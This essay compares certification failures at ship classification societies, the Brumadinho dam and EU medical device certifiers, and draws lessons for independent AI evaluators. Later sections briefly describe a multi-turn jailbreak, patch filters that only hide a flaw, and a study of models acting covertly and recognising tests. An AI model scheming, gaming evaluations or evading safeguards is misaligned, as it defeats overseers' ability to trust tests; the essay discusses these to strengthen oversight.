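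A ship has a thorough "special" survey every five years, a lighter one each year and an intermediate one between special surveys. On an old tanker the main worry is corrosion. Surveyors measure how much the steel has thinned, and the owner must replace any that has thinned beyond a set limit.

Insurers normally require a class certificate before they cover a ship. Oil companies consider which society classed a tanker when they hire it, and port inspectors consider the society when they decide which ships to board. None of them can easily check the hull themselves, because ships in port are usually loading or unloading and nobody can enter a full tank.

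### Class hopping

An owner facing an expensive repair may switch to a more lenient society that will not demand it. This practice, called class hopping, is shipping's version of opinion shopping. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, examined whether owners also change flag or society to attract fewer inspections, since port inspectors pick ships partly on those two factors.

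A study of inspection records for 7,500 vessels over six years found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or class, as were ships that had changed before. This is consistent with owners avoiding scrutiny but does not prove it. Old ships in poor condition also get sold, and a buyer may prefer a society it already uses.

Class hopping is hard to count because many ships change societies for ordinary business reasons, and a count of transfers would include them. For example, when the French society Bureau Veritas passed 10,000 ships, *Bureau Veritas Classed Fleet Passes 10,000 Vessels* (Cruise Industry News, 2012) attributed the growth partly to a "significant inflow" of ships already in service.

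### The surveys of the Erika

The Erika broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, from the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, blamed poor maintenance and rapid corrosion around one pair of ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable. In 24 years the ship had had eight names, three flags and four societies. The last two societies both knew about the tanks:

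- In April 1997 Bureau Veritas found that parts of the tanks had lost up to 19% of their steel and judged their condition unacceptable.
- In February 1998 the ship's manager was considering a move to RINA, an Italian society. RINA's surveyor found holes in the deck and cracked frames in the tanks, and reported that the ship was unacceptable without major repairs. The manager postponed the move.
- In June 1998, with a special survey due, the ship moved to RINA and went to a yard in Montenegro for repairs. Surveyors had the steel measured at about 7,000 points, the yard replaced about 100 tonnes of it, and RINA gave the ship its highest class.
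- In November 1999 a RINA surveyor saw thinning steel in the same tanks but did not measure it. RINA asked for measurements by January 2000 and let the ship sail. It sank less than three weeks later.

After the sinking, Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* cited the ship's use of four societies as a sign that class hopping, or switching between societies, was too easy. But RINA had its own surveyor's damning report when it took on the Erika, and an agreement among the societies already required it to accept the previous society's outstanding demands.

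The larger failure was in checking the repairs. The commission thought 7,000 measurements were too few for a ship of that size. It noted that the owner and society should have planned the survey almost a year ahead, and that RINA's surveyor was not always present during the work. Some new deck plates were 12 millimetres thick, while the originals had been 16, and paint over deep pits made the ship look sound.

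RINA replied that it had "substantially complied" with the rules and that owners and managers were solely responsible for maintenance, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. ITIC's *Erika* reports that French courts later held RINA liable for negligent certification.

No other inspectors caught the problem. Oil companies inspected the Erika seven times in its last year, and port inspectors boarded it at least once a year, but none of them examined the structure inside the tanks. The master knew that the tanks were heavily corroded, but even he pointed out that the ship had recently had a major survey and held RINA's highest class.

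### The surveys of the Prestige

The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker, broke up off Spain in November 2002 with much of its 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil still on board. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) describes no recent change of classification society. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had carried out the 1996 and 2001 special surveys, and in 2001 it had the yard replace a lot of corroded steel in the tank where the hull later failed.

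At the annual survey in Dubai in May 2002, the ABS surveyor wrongly recorded, perhaps because of a language misunderstanding, that the ship had no cargo heating, and so skipped two ballast tanks that the rules required ABS to inspect. This mistake probably did not cause the ship's loss, because the damage seems to have started in a neighbouring tank.

The rules did not require an annual inspection of that neighbouring tank because they classed it as a cargo tank, and oil protects steel from corrosion. But the tank had bare steel walls and had carried cargo only once since the ship gained approval to use it that way in March 2001. If the rules had classed it as a ballast tank, an ABS surveyor would have had to look inside every year, though an inspection might not have revealed the weakness.

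The authority concluded that ABS had surveyed the ship properly apart from some discrepancies. The Bahamas had registered the ship, so the authority was not a neutral judge. French investigators tentatively blamed a corroded bulkhead, or internal wall. The authority thought this unlikely because the yard had renewed the bulkhead's upper two thirds 18 months earlier.

The societies also investigated themselves when ABS asked their trade association, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to audit ABS's surveys. According to Marine Link's *Prestige issues report*, IACS used its own quality secretary and senior auditors. Observers from the European Union, the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency), the tanker owners' association and the Bahamas accompanied them, and none disagreed with the finding that the surveys were thorough. Observers make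 such an audit more credible, but the societies' own association still chose the auditors.

### Making the records follow the ship

The French commission recommended that the old society send its complete file to the new one when a ship changes class. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires this of every society that it recognises. A transfer works as follows:

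1. The old society sends the ship's complete history, including any overdue surveys, overdue repairs and limits on how the ship may operate.
2. The owner completes all the overdue work as the old society specified. Until then, the new society may not issue certificates.
3. The new society tells the old one when, where and how the owner dealt with each item.

Societies must also report transfers and overdue work within 72 hours to a database that port inspectors share. If a ship is changing class for safety reasons, the flag state must have a chance to say whether the ship needs a full inspection.

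The societies' own rules are stricter for old ships. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* explains that once a ship is 15 years old, the society that ordered the overdue work must itself confirm that the owner has done it. A ship 20 or more years old needs a full special survey, including time in dry dock, before it can change societies.

These rules would not necessarily have saved the Erika. Its owner had until January 2000 to complete the last measurements, so in December nothing was overdue and the ban on new certificates would not have applied. The rules would have given a new society the ship's file and required it to do a full survey, but RINA also had plenty of information and did a full survey in 1998. A transfer rule stops an owner from hiding a known defect, but someone still has to check that the defect was repaired well enough.

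### Inspecting and fining the societies

Under the regulation, the European Commission decides which societies may certify ships for EU countries. A society must not be controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders, or depend substantially on one company for revenue. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years. It can also inspect ships at random, and societies may issue certificates only to owners who agree to these inspections.

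Societies also had to set up a body by June 2011 to check and certify their quality systems. This requirement goes further than the audit after the Prestige, because the body must be able to act independently of the societies and the Commission periodically assesses it.

The Commission can fine a society for serious failures, but the total may not exceed 5% of the society's average annual turnover from work the regulation covers. For a society with €200 million of that turnover, the limit would be €10 million, while ITIC puts the damage from the Erika at roughly €500 million. The Commission can also withdraw recognition, which is the greater threat, and it must do so if a society tries to insure itself against the fines. But thousands of ships might need new certificates at once if a large society lost recognition, so the threat is less believable for a large society than for a small one.

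### Scoring societies by their ships

Port inspectors provide a separate check on the societies. The countries in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, most of them European, inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain the worst until the owners fix them. They publish the inspection results every year, along with a ranking of the societies. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*, from the German shipping authorities, says inspectors in German ports find defects on about half the ships they board and detain about 4%.

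Detentions are common enough to reveal a difference between societies. If inspectors board 1,000 ships from each of two societies and detain 40 from one and 80 from the other, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which used European and Asian records from 2010 to 2021, also identified class as one of the factors in detentions.

Scoring also gives owners a reason to avoid lenient societies. Inspectors are more likely to board ships classed by a society with a poor record, and a detained ship earns nothing. An owner might then switch to a society with a better score, but that society would damage its own record if it accepted many bad ships.

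The weakness is that inspectors score only what they can see. The Erika's inspection priority was never higher than 12 points, while a bulk carrier that nearly ran aground on the same night had 22. In May 1999 inspectors in Sardinia carried out an "extended" inspection of the Erika but checked only its certificates, relying on paperwork from the society they were supposed to check. Their clean report cancelled an earlier Norwegian request to give the ship priority.

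### Which remedies can claim credit

RINA evidently became stricter after the scandal, at least for a while, and it acted before any new law required it to. Marine Link's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that the society withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000, after internal checks that followed the sinking.

Large tanker spills have become much rarer, but they were already declining before the Erika sank, and several other things changed too. The main rival explanation is the double hull, a second layer of steel that can keep the oil in when the outer one fails. Double hulls did not make surveys less important. A panel at EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, listed corrosion and differences in what class surveys cover among its concerns about the new design.

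The evidence is more direct for port inspections. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff) compared 874 repeated inspections from Swedish records for 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer defects at the next inspection. Some of the drop may have come from owners fixing the parts inspectors check, which would not include the inside of a ballast tank.

The transfer rules probably made it harder for shipowners to avoid repairs by switching classification societies, though nobody knows how common this "class hopping" was, so a fall would be hard to measure. The fines and the independent quality body deserve less credit. Most of the transfer rules came from an earlier directive, but the EU added the fines and the quality body only in 2009, so they cannot explain any improvement in the decade after the Erika sank.

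### Passing on an AI evaluator's open findings

A developer that changes evaluators could face a similar transfer rule. The old evaluator would send its last report and unresolved findings directly to the new one, so the developer could not edit them. The new evaluator could not approve the next model until the developer had fixed the overdue problems. The developer's contract with the old evaluator would have to permit the transfer, because confidentiality clauses could otherwise block it.

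Several details from shipping would matter:

- Deadlines. A finding can only become overdue if it has a date attached. The Erika also shows why the new evaluator should take over findings that are not yet overdue, with their original deadlines.
- Successor models. A ship keeps its hull through eight names, but a developer may replace a model within months. If the old model helped users to make a weapon, the finding should stay open until someone has tested the new model for the same problem.
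- Proof of repair. If the developer adds a filter that blocks the exact prompts in the report, the model may look fixed, much like the Erika's painted deck. The new evaluator should try different prompts aimed at the same weakness.
- Labels. A developer should not be able to avoid a test by calling a model a minor update or an internal tool. As with the Prestige's tank, the decision to test should depend on what the model can do and how people use it.

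The old evaluator should not have an absolute veto, because it could be wrong or could use the veto to punish a customer for leaving. A regulator or arbitrator could settle disputes about whether a repair is adequate. As with rotation, the new evaluator should run some tests of its own before it reads the old file.

### Finding outcomes to score AI evaluators by

Catastrophes are too rare to be used to score AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator clears 30 models, three of them wrongly, and each wrongly cleared model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The other 97% of the time, this evaluator would have the same record as one that made no mistakes. AI regulators would therefore need to base scores on a more common event, comparable to the detention of a ship.

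Incident reports are one possible basis for scoring AI evaluators. They might record that users got past a model's safeguards, or that a model took a harmful action nobody had asked for. But popular models will have more incidents regardless of who tested them. A model with 40 incidents among 100 million users has a lower rate than one with 10 among 10 million. Developers also decide much of what gets reported, so a score based on raw counts would favour evaluators whose clients hide incidents over those whose clients report them.

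Counting only incidents that contradict an evaluator's specific findings would be fairer. An evaluator's score should fall if it reported that a safeguard resisted attack and an amateur defeats it within a week, but the failure of a safeguard it was never asked to test is little evidence about its work. Even then, frequent small failures may not predict rare large ones, just as a ship's faulty lifeboat is little evidence about the steel in its tanks. Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for ranking evaluators.

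Back-checks like those in Gujarat resemble port inspections more closely. A government institute could run them on every evaluator and publish how often its results differed from the evaluator's. Suppose a careful evaluator is wrong in 4% of its results and a careless one in 12%. If the institute retests ten results from the careless evaluator, there is a 28% chance it finds no errors (0.88¹⁰). If it retests 100 results from each, it should find about 12 errors from the careless evaluator and about 4 from the careful one. The institute should spread its retests over many models, because one bad set-up can spoil every result from a single model.

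The institute would also need to judge evaluators by the methods available when they did the work. A technique invented a year later may reveal an ability that no competent tester could have found at the time. The developer should hear about that discovery because it matters for safety, but it should not lower the evaluator's score.

The institute would need the same access the original evaluator had to at least a few models, chosen at random. Otherwise, it would repeat the mistake of port inspectors who judge a ship from its deck. With that access, regulators could copy the most useful part of the shipping system and test more of the models tested by evaluators with poor scores. A developer that chose a lenient evaluator would get an easier first test but face more government testing.

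## The Brumadinho dam and the ban on advising those one certifies

A shipowner who dislikes a classification society's demands can move the ship to another society. The mining company Vale had additional leverage over the engineers who certified one of its dams in Brazil, because it also hired them for design work. The dam, near the town of Brumadinho, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed about 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable.

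### What the certifiers had to judge

A tailings dam holds back the wet, finely ground waste left after a mine extracts its ore. The Brumadinho dam grew in ten stages over 37 years by the upstream method, in which each new wall stands partly on the waste behind the previous one. Wet tailings can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that liquefaction destroyed the dam. The slope collapsed in under ten seconds, and about three quarters of the stored tailings poured out within five minutes. The panel described a steep, badly drained dam full of heavy, brittle tailings, and attributed the final failure to slow internal movement combined with heavy rain. Vale's lawyers had hired the panel to examine technical causes only, so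 it did not judge the certifiers.

The dam gave almost no visible warning. Drone video taken seven days before the collapse showed no signs of distress, and neither ground radar nor the instruments inside the dam detected significant movement. The warning came from calculations of the factor of safety, which is the strength available to resist a slide divided by the load. At 1.0 the slope is about to fail, and at 1.3 it has a 30% margin. If the real strength is 10% lower than the engineers estimated, a slope with a calculated factor of 1.3 still holds, because its real factor is 1.17, but one with a calculated factor of 1.09 fails, because its real factor is 0.98.

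### A certifier that had designed part of the dam

After the collapse, Vale's board set up an investigative committee led by Ellen Gracie Northfleet, a retired Supreme Court justice. Jasi's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* describes the published summary of the committee's report. The committee was not neutral, since Vale appointed it, but its findings mostly count against Vale, which makes them more believable.

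An outside auditor recommended in 2003 that Vale analyse the risk of liquefaction, and Vale received the same advice every year from 2010 to 2013. The consulting firm Geoconsultoria did the analysis in 2014, using data from 2005. It ran new tests in 2016, and the first results were unfavourable. Geoconsultoria then used a method the committee called "questionable", obtained an acceptable factor of safety and certified the dam. According to the committee, the method Geoconsultoria's own subcontractor had recommended would have indicated imminent failure.

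Geoconsultoria had designed parts of the dam that it certified. Its founder, Paulo Abrão, also sat on Vale's panel of dam experts, which gave opinions on questions that Geoconsultoria was working on. This is the self-review threat from the accountants' code. A firm is reluctant to admit that its own design was poor, and it can also repeat a mistake in good faith. An engineer who overestimated the strength of the tailings when designing a wall will probably overestimate it again when checking the wall.

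### How TÜV SÜD came to sign

The consultant changed for the next certification. The account below combines the committee's findings with Brazilian prosecutors' case, which the defendants dispute.

1. In 2017 outside risk analyses produced low factors of safety, the committee found. Prosecutors say that one consultant, Potamos, calculated 1.06 for liquefaction, while Vale's expert panel had recommended at least 1.3, and that Potamos would not certify the dam on that basis.
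2. Vale gave the certification to TÜV SÜD, which had worked alongside Potamos. Prosecutors allege that it did so to get a signature.
3. In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably not pass. Namba expected Vale to push them against the wall, as always, and ask whether they would sign anyway.
4. Vale and TÜV SÜD met to discuss the certificate, and Vale reportedly put pressure on TÜV SÜD to issue it. The committee found that a contract for TÜV SÜD to do design work bore the next day's date.
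5. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09, accepted a minimum of 1.05 and declared the dam stable in June 2018, and again in September. The committee called the minimum "at least inappropriate from a technical standpoint".

The date on the design contract is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Vale traded the work for a signature. The two companies must have discussed the contract before the meeting, and consultants often have several jobs with one large client. But TÜV SÜD's staff did not need an explicit offer to know that they could lose other work if they refused to sign.

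The group at Vale that supervised its outside certifiers also hired the same companies for other services, and it reported to the iron ore business whose dams they were certifying. A certifier who gave this group bad news about a dam was therefore also disappointing a client that bought design work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm makes a profit of 10,000 from certifying a dam and 500,000 from design work for the same client. Losing the client would cost the firm 510,000, compared with 10,000 if it only certified the dam, so the client can put far more pressure on it without raising the certification fee.

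### What the companies say and what the courts have decided

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* records that TÜV SÜD expressed condolences but accepted no responsibility and offered no compensation. The company has maintained that its declarations complied with the law and the technical standards of the time.

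Vale's general counsel said the committee's report contained "no new facts, nor surprises", according to Engineering News' *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster* (2020). Vale also said it was already working on the issues raised in most of the recommendations. In 2022 the SEC sued Vale for misleading investors. It alleged that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates, which Vale denied, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, according to NYU SEED, a database of such cases, so the allegations never went to trial.

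The criminal and civil cases were still unfinished in early December 2026:

- In Brazil, a criminal trial opened in Belo Horizonte on 23 February. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), from a human rights group that has filed its own complaint against TÜV SÜD, says that 16 employees of the two companies face charges including 272 counts of homicide, a total that includes two unborn children.
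- In April a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, according to Agência Brasil (2026). A lower court had dismissed it for lack of evidence that Schvartsman was involved.
- In June the same court was due to begin hearing requests from a Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers to end the prosecution, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*.
- In Munich, more than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD under Brazilian law. Their lawyers' account, Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), says that the court held hearings in May and still had to take evidence from a technical expert and witnesses. The engineers who certified the dam are to testify there, as Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão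 ouvidos*, reported on 1 December.
- Munich prosecutors expected to finish a separate criminal investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The civil case depends partly on what would have happened without the certificate. The claimants argue that a refusal would have led to evacuations, public warnings and limits on the mine's operation. Vale's own emergency studies support the argument about evacuation, since they indicated that the tailings would reach the administrative buildings in about a minute. Vale might also have looked for another certifier, as it had already done once if prosecutors are right about Potamos.

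### Research on auditors who also give advice

Brumadinho shows how advisory work can compromise a certification, but we can't tell from one disaster how often this happens. Accounting researchers have studied the question across thousands of companies by comparing what each company pays its auditor for other services with the quality of its accounts.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that American companies that bought relatively more nonaudit services from their auditors had larger discretionary accruals, and more often just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reexamined the question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* After adjusting the accruals for each company's performance, they found no systematic sign of harm.

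*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined auditors' decisions instead of accruals. It looked at financially distressed companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the business might fail. Auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to give the warning. Fear for their reputation may have outweighed the fees, because a warning is public and an auditor who wrongly withholds it can face lawsuits.

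Some evidence also suggests that advising a company helps an auditor check its accounts. An auditor who prepares a company's tax returns learns how its business works and may notice errors that another auditor would miss. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found that companies which paid their auditors more for tax services later had to correct their accounts less often, while those that paid more for unspecified other services had to correct them more often. Well-run companies may buy more tax advice, so the tax result does not prove that the auditors' knowledge helped.

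Fees already paid may be the wrong thing to measure, because a tester who hopes for future work has more to lose than one who has finished. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found that before American law banned most consulting for audit clients, audit quality was lower at companies that went on to buy more services from their auditor. Of the studies here, this one is closest to what prosecutors describe at Brumadinho.

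The research does not show that all side income corrupts auditors. It gives more reason to worry about future contracts than about past ones, and it provides little evidence about testers who check their own designs, because few auditors of listed companies are now allowed to do that. AI evaluators also lack some of the pressures that keep auditors honest, such as regular inspection and a long history of lawsuits, so favourable findings about auditors may not apply to them.

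### Four ways to separate testing from advice

A full ban would bar a tester from selling any other service to the firm it tests. It would have kept Geoconsultoria from certifying its own work and TÜV SÜD from taking the design contract. But where experts are scarce, some would give up testing because advising pays better, and the remaining testers might know less.

A cap on fees permits some advice. European law limits an auditor's fees for other services to 70% of its average audit fees, so an auditor that earns €1 million a year from audits could earn another €700,000 from permitted advice. The cap limits how much income the auditor can lose by giving an unfavourable report, but it doesn't prevent the auditor from reviewing its own work. An auditor that designed something for a small fee will still be reluctant to criticise it.

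A waiting period makes it harder for a client to reward a lenient test with an advisory contract. It works less well when the advice comes before the test. A dam can stand for decades, and a two-year wait would not have made Geoconsultoria a suitable judge of walls it had designed. A tester should not test anything it helped to design for as long as the client uses it.

Requiring separate business units is the weakest of these rules. A tester from another department may question the designer's assumptions, which makes an honest error less likely to go unnoticed. But the whole organisation could still lose its design work over an unfavourable report, and the separation depends on managers who want both departments to do well.

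The best combination for AI evaluators with deep access is a permanent ban on testing anything they helped to build and the ban on other paid work during and after a fixed-term contract. Evaluators could still advise developers they do not test. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement, mainly to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Both bans could go into those terms. Otherwise each evaluator would have to request the bans itself and might lose the job to one that did not.

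### What AI evaluators sell besides tests

Some organisations that test AI models also sell developers the data to train them. Scale AI built its business on training data and also publishes rankings of models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) chose it as an outside evaluator. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy 49% of the company for about $14 billion. This does not show that Scale AI misreported a result, but a ban on advisory work would not be enough in such a case, because a developer owns part of the company that tests its competitors' models.

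Selling developers test questions or practice environments can also make scores misleading, even if the evaluator is honest. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble the evaluator's tests, the model's score may rise without the model becoming more capable or safer in general.

Epoch AI, a research group, faced similar questions over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. Epoch said its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some of them as a check. Withholding problems protects the test better than a verbal promise does,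 because a model that scores much worse on the hidden problems has probably benefited from seeing the rest.

Paid red-teaming is harder to classify, since attacking a model's safeguards is itself a test. A red team can still evaluate the model independently if it only reports what it found. If it privately tells the developer that the safeguards are ready and then evaluates them for the public, a bad result would contradict its earlier advice. A safety consultant who recommended the safeguards is in the same position as Larkfield, the invented evaluator, and should not test them.

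The non-profit METR has a stricter policy on money than most evaluators. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy means METR need not fear losing a larger contract, but it would not prevent self-review, which can arise from unpaid advice as easily as from paid work.

### When the developer asks how to fix a flaw

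Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but will do so if the user spreads the request over ten messages. The developer asks how to fix this. Refusing to answer would protect the evaluator's independence, but the evaluator may understand the flaw better than anyone else, so refusing could leave the public exposed for longer.

An evaluator's job includes giving the developer some help. Brundage and colleagues expect audit reports to contain recommendations as well as conclusions. The evaluator can show the developer how to reproduce the flaw and say what a repair must achieve (here, that the safeguard should consider the whole conversation rather than one message at a time). Neither kind of help commits the evaluator to a particular solution, so it can still test the repair without judging its own work.

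When the developer asks whether a proposed filter will work, an evaluator that says yes has a reason to pass the filter later. The evaluator can instead point out a gap it has noticed, or offer to test the finished filter. If the evaluator writes the filter or chooses the examples that train it, another organisation should do the testing.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has done work close to the line between evaluating and advising a developer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes its joint project with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. In the project's tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The paper also reports that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which might explain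 part of the drop. Disclosing this weakness is a good sign, and such research would be difficult without cooperation between evaluators and developers. But if OpenAI used the method in a product, an evaluator that had not helped develop it should be the one to certify that it worked.

An emergency justifies an exception to the ban on advising. If the model is already public and the evaluator knows how to fix the flaw, it should help immediately and record what it did. It should charge no extra fee, so that finding a flaw never becomes a way to win consulting work. Another evaluator should test the repair, but the first can keep testing parts of the model it did not help fix.

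## European medical device certifiers and the inspection of inspectors

A ban on advisory work is useful only if someone checks that testers obey it. European law barred medical device certifiers from advising the manufacturers they assessed, but in 2012 a Slovak certifier told undercover journalists that it was prepared to "cross the line". Over the next few years, teams of national and EU officials inspected the certifiers, and many stopped certifying devices. A new law then required the rest to reapply for approval, and so few qualified in time that the EU had to postpone its deadlines.

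### How notified bodies work

In the United States, a government agency reviews the riskiest new medical devices before they go on sale. In Europe, notified bodies do this job. They are mostly private firms that national governments designate to certify devices. A notified body reviews the manufacturer's design and clinical evidence and audits its factory. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

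The manufacturer pays the notified body and may choose one in any participating country, as long as its designation covers that type of device. A certificate from a lenient body gives access to the same market as one from a strict body. Standards varied because each government designated and supervised the bodies in its own country. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* called the system only as strong as its weakest link. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports that, before the reforms, bodies differed greatly in how deeply they examined clinical evidence.

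### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012 journalists from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as a manufacturer and offered a fictitious metal hip implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries. They based the design on a real implant that had failed and been recalled worldwide. Their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

*BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012), which carries the BMJ's own summary, reports that certification bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates. A certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000, and only a few bodies said they would insist on a clinical study. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely "if ever" failed. An official at a Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, though the body later insisted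 that it followed the law. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the Slovak body EVPU provisionally approved the fake hip's design.

Much of this evidence is sales talk from bodies responding to the journalists' requests for quotations. A body that promised an easy review might still have noticed the metal ions when it read the file. The 14 bodies also may not have been typical of the 70 or more then operating. But EVPU's approval is hard to excuse, because the file contained the bad test results.

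The investigation added to existing pressure for reform. The Commission and national governments had agreed on an action plan in February 2012, after the scandal over PIP breast implants, and the Commission proposed a new law that September, a month before the journalists published.

In 2008 the Commission had considered the more radical step of moving the assessment of high-risk devices to the European Medicines Agency. ICIJ reports that manufacturers and notified bodies firmly opposed the idea, while doctors, academics and patients largely supported it. By 2012 the Commission had dropped it, reasoning that the existing system was not fundamentally unsound and that a central regulator would be too costly for manufacturers and the EU budget. Manufacturers therefore continued to choose and pay their certifiers, and the reforms had to work mainly by supervising the certifiers more strictly.

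### Joint assessments and surprise visits

In a joint assessment, officials from a notified body's own country inspect it together with experts from other countries and the European Commission. Taking part was voluntary at first. By May 2014, joint assessments had covered 22 of the 23 countries that had notified bodies, according to the Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). Every assessment found between 5 and 20 faults, and some were major in about half of the countries. The most common problems were weak evidence of staff qualifications, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence, and poor sampling of the technical files for medium-risk devices.

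These results reflect badly on national supervision. By the end of 2012, nearly every country with bodies that handled high-risk devices had rechecked those bodies and confirmed their designations, though at least eight countries had required corrections or imposed limits. The joint teams then found faults everywhere they went. A government may be reluctant to restrict a local firm, or its officials may lack the expertise to judge one. Inspectors from outside the country help with both problems.

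In September 2013 the Commission made joint assessments compulsory before a country could designate a body or renew its designation. It also clarified what knowledge and experience the staff needed. One of the first five compulsory assessments led to the rejection of a new applicant.

The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit factories without warning, take samples from the production line, and check that the raw material a manufacturer had bought matched the number of products it had made. Notified bodies already had the right to make surprise visits. But of 22 bodies that the joint teams assessed in the year to February 2014, only five had ever made one, although 14 of the others had reserved the right in their contracts or terms. A certifier that made surprise visits risked losing clients to one that did not. By April 2014 national authorities had told 41 of 42 bodies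 at a meeting to take the recommendation into account, and most of the bodies had begun trials or real visits. An AI evaluator with a contractual right to make unannounced checks might be just as reluctant to use it unless a regulator required every evaluator to do so.

### How many certifiers left

The number of notified bodies fell from 81 to 56 within a few years, according to The Irish Times. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reports that the number working under the main medical device directive dropped from 73 to 63 in one year. The director of Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association, attributed the general decline to tighter regulation and to regulators' demands for greater competence.

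These net figures combine bodies that lost their designation with others that merged or gave up the work. Few seem to have lost their designation outright. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reported that regulators had sanctioned at least five bodies after the first 12 joint audits, and that three had lost their approval under the main directive. The European Commission later counted only one complete loss of designation as a result of the voluntary assessments, perhaps because a body can lose one approval and keep another. Several bodies stopped certifying devices in 2013 before anyone had announced an assessment. Inspections can therefore remove weak certifiers without a formal ban, although some competent ones may also decide the work is no longer worth the effort.

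The remaining bodies appear to have become stricter. They withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014 for reasons including serious faults and manufacturers' refusal to be audited, according to Medtech Insight's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015). Medtech Insight's *45% Leap In Notified-Body Certificates Withdrawn From Device Firms* (2017) reported a further rise in withdrawals and named tougher regulation as a likely cause.

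### The shortage after the new law

Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the old directives on medical devices, required every notified body to apply for a new designation. Official figures in *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020) show that 44 of the 49 existing bodies outside Turkey had applied by December 2020. Only 18 bodies held the new designation then, five months before the law was due to take effect. The number of designated bodies reached 52 in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

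The new rules applied to devices already on sale as well as new ones, so manufacturers had to get thousands of products recertified. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. By the end of February 2026 the totals were about 32,000 applications and 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey* (2026). Waiting times are a better guide to the backlog than the gap between these totals, because one application can lead to several certificates and many applications concern changes to certificates already issued. Most notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract to issue a new certificate for a manufacturer's quality system, and certificates that also covered a product often took longer.

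The EU originally gave existing devices until May 2024 to meet the new rules. In 2023 it extended the deadline to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. The Commission blames the small number of designated bodies, the stricter requirements and manufacturers who were not ready. The pandemic also delayed the law by a year and made factory audits harder. Even in 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half the applications they received were complete. Fraser, Redberg and Melvin (2025) calculate in *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* that the reform will have taken 20 years by 2027.

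The shortage of certifiers has since eased. The European Commission judges that certifiers now have about as much capacity as under the old rules, and RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that they cut staff in 2025 because they had less work.

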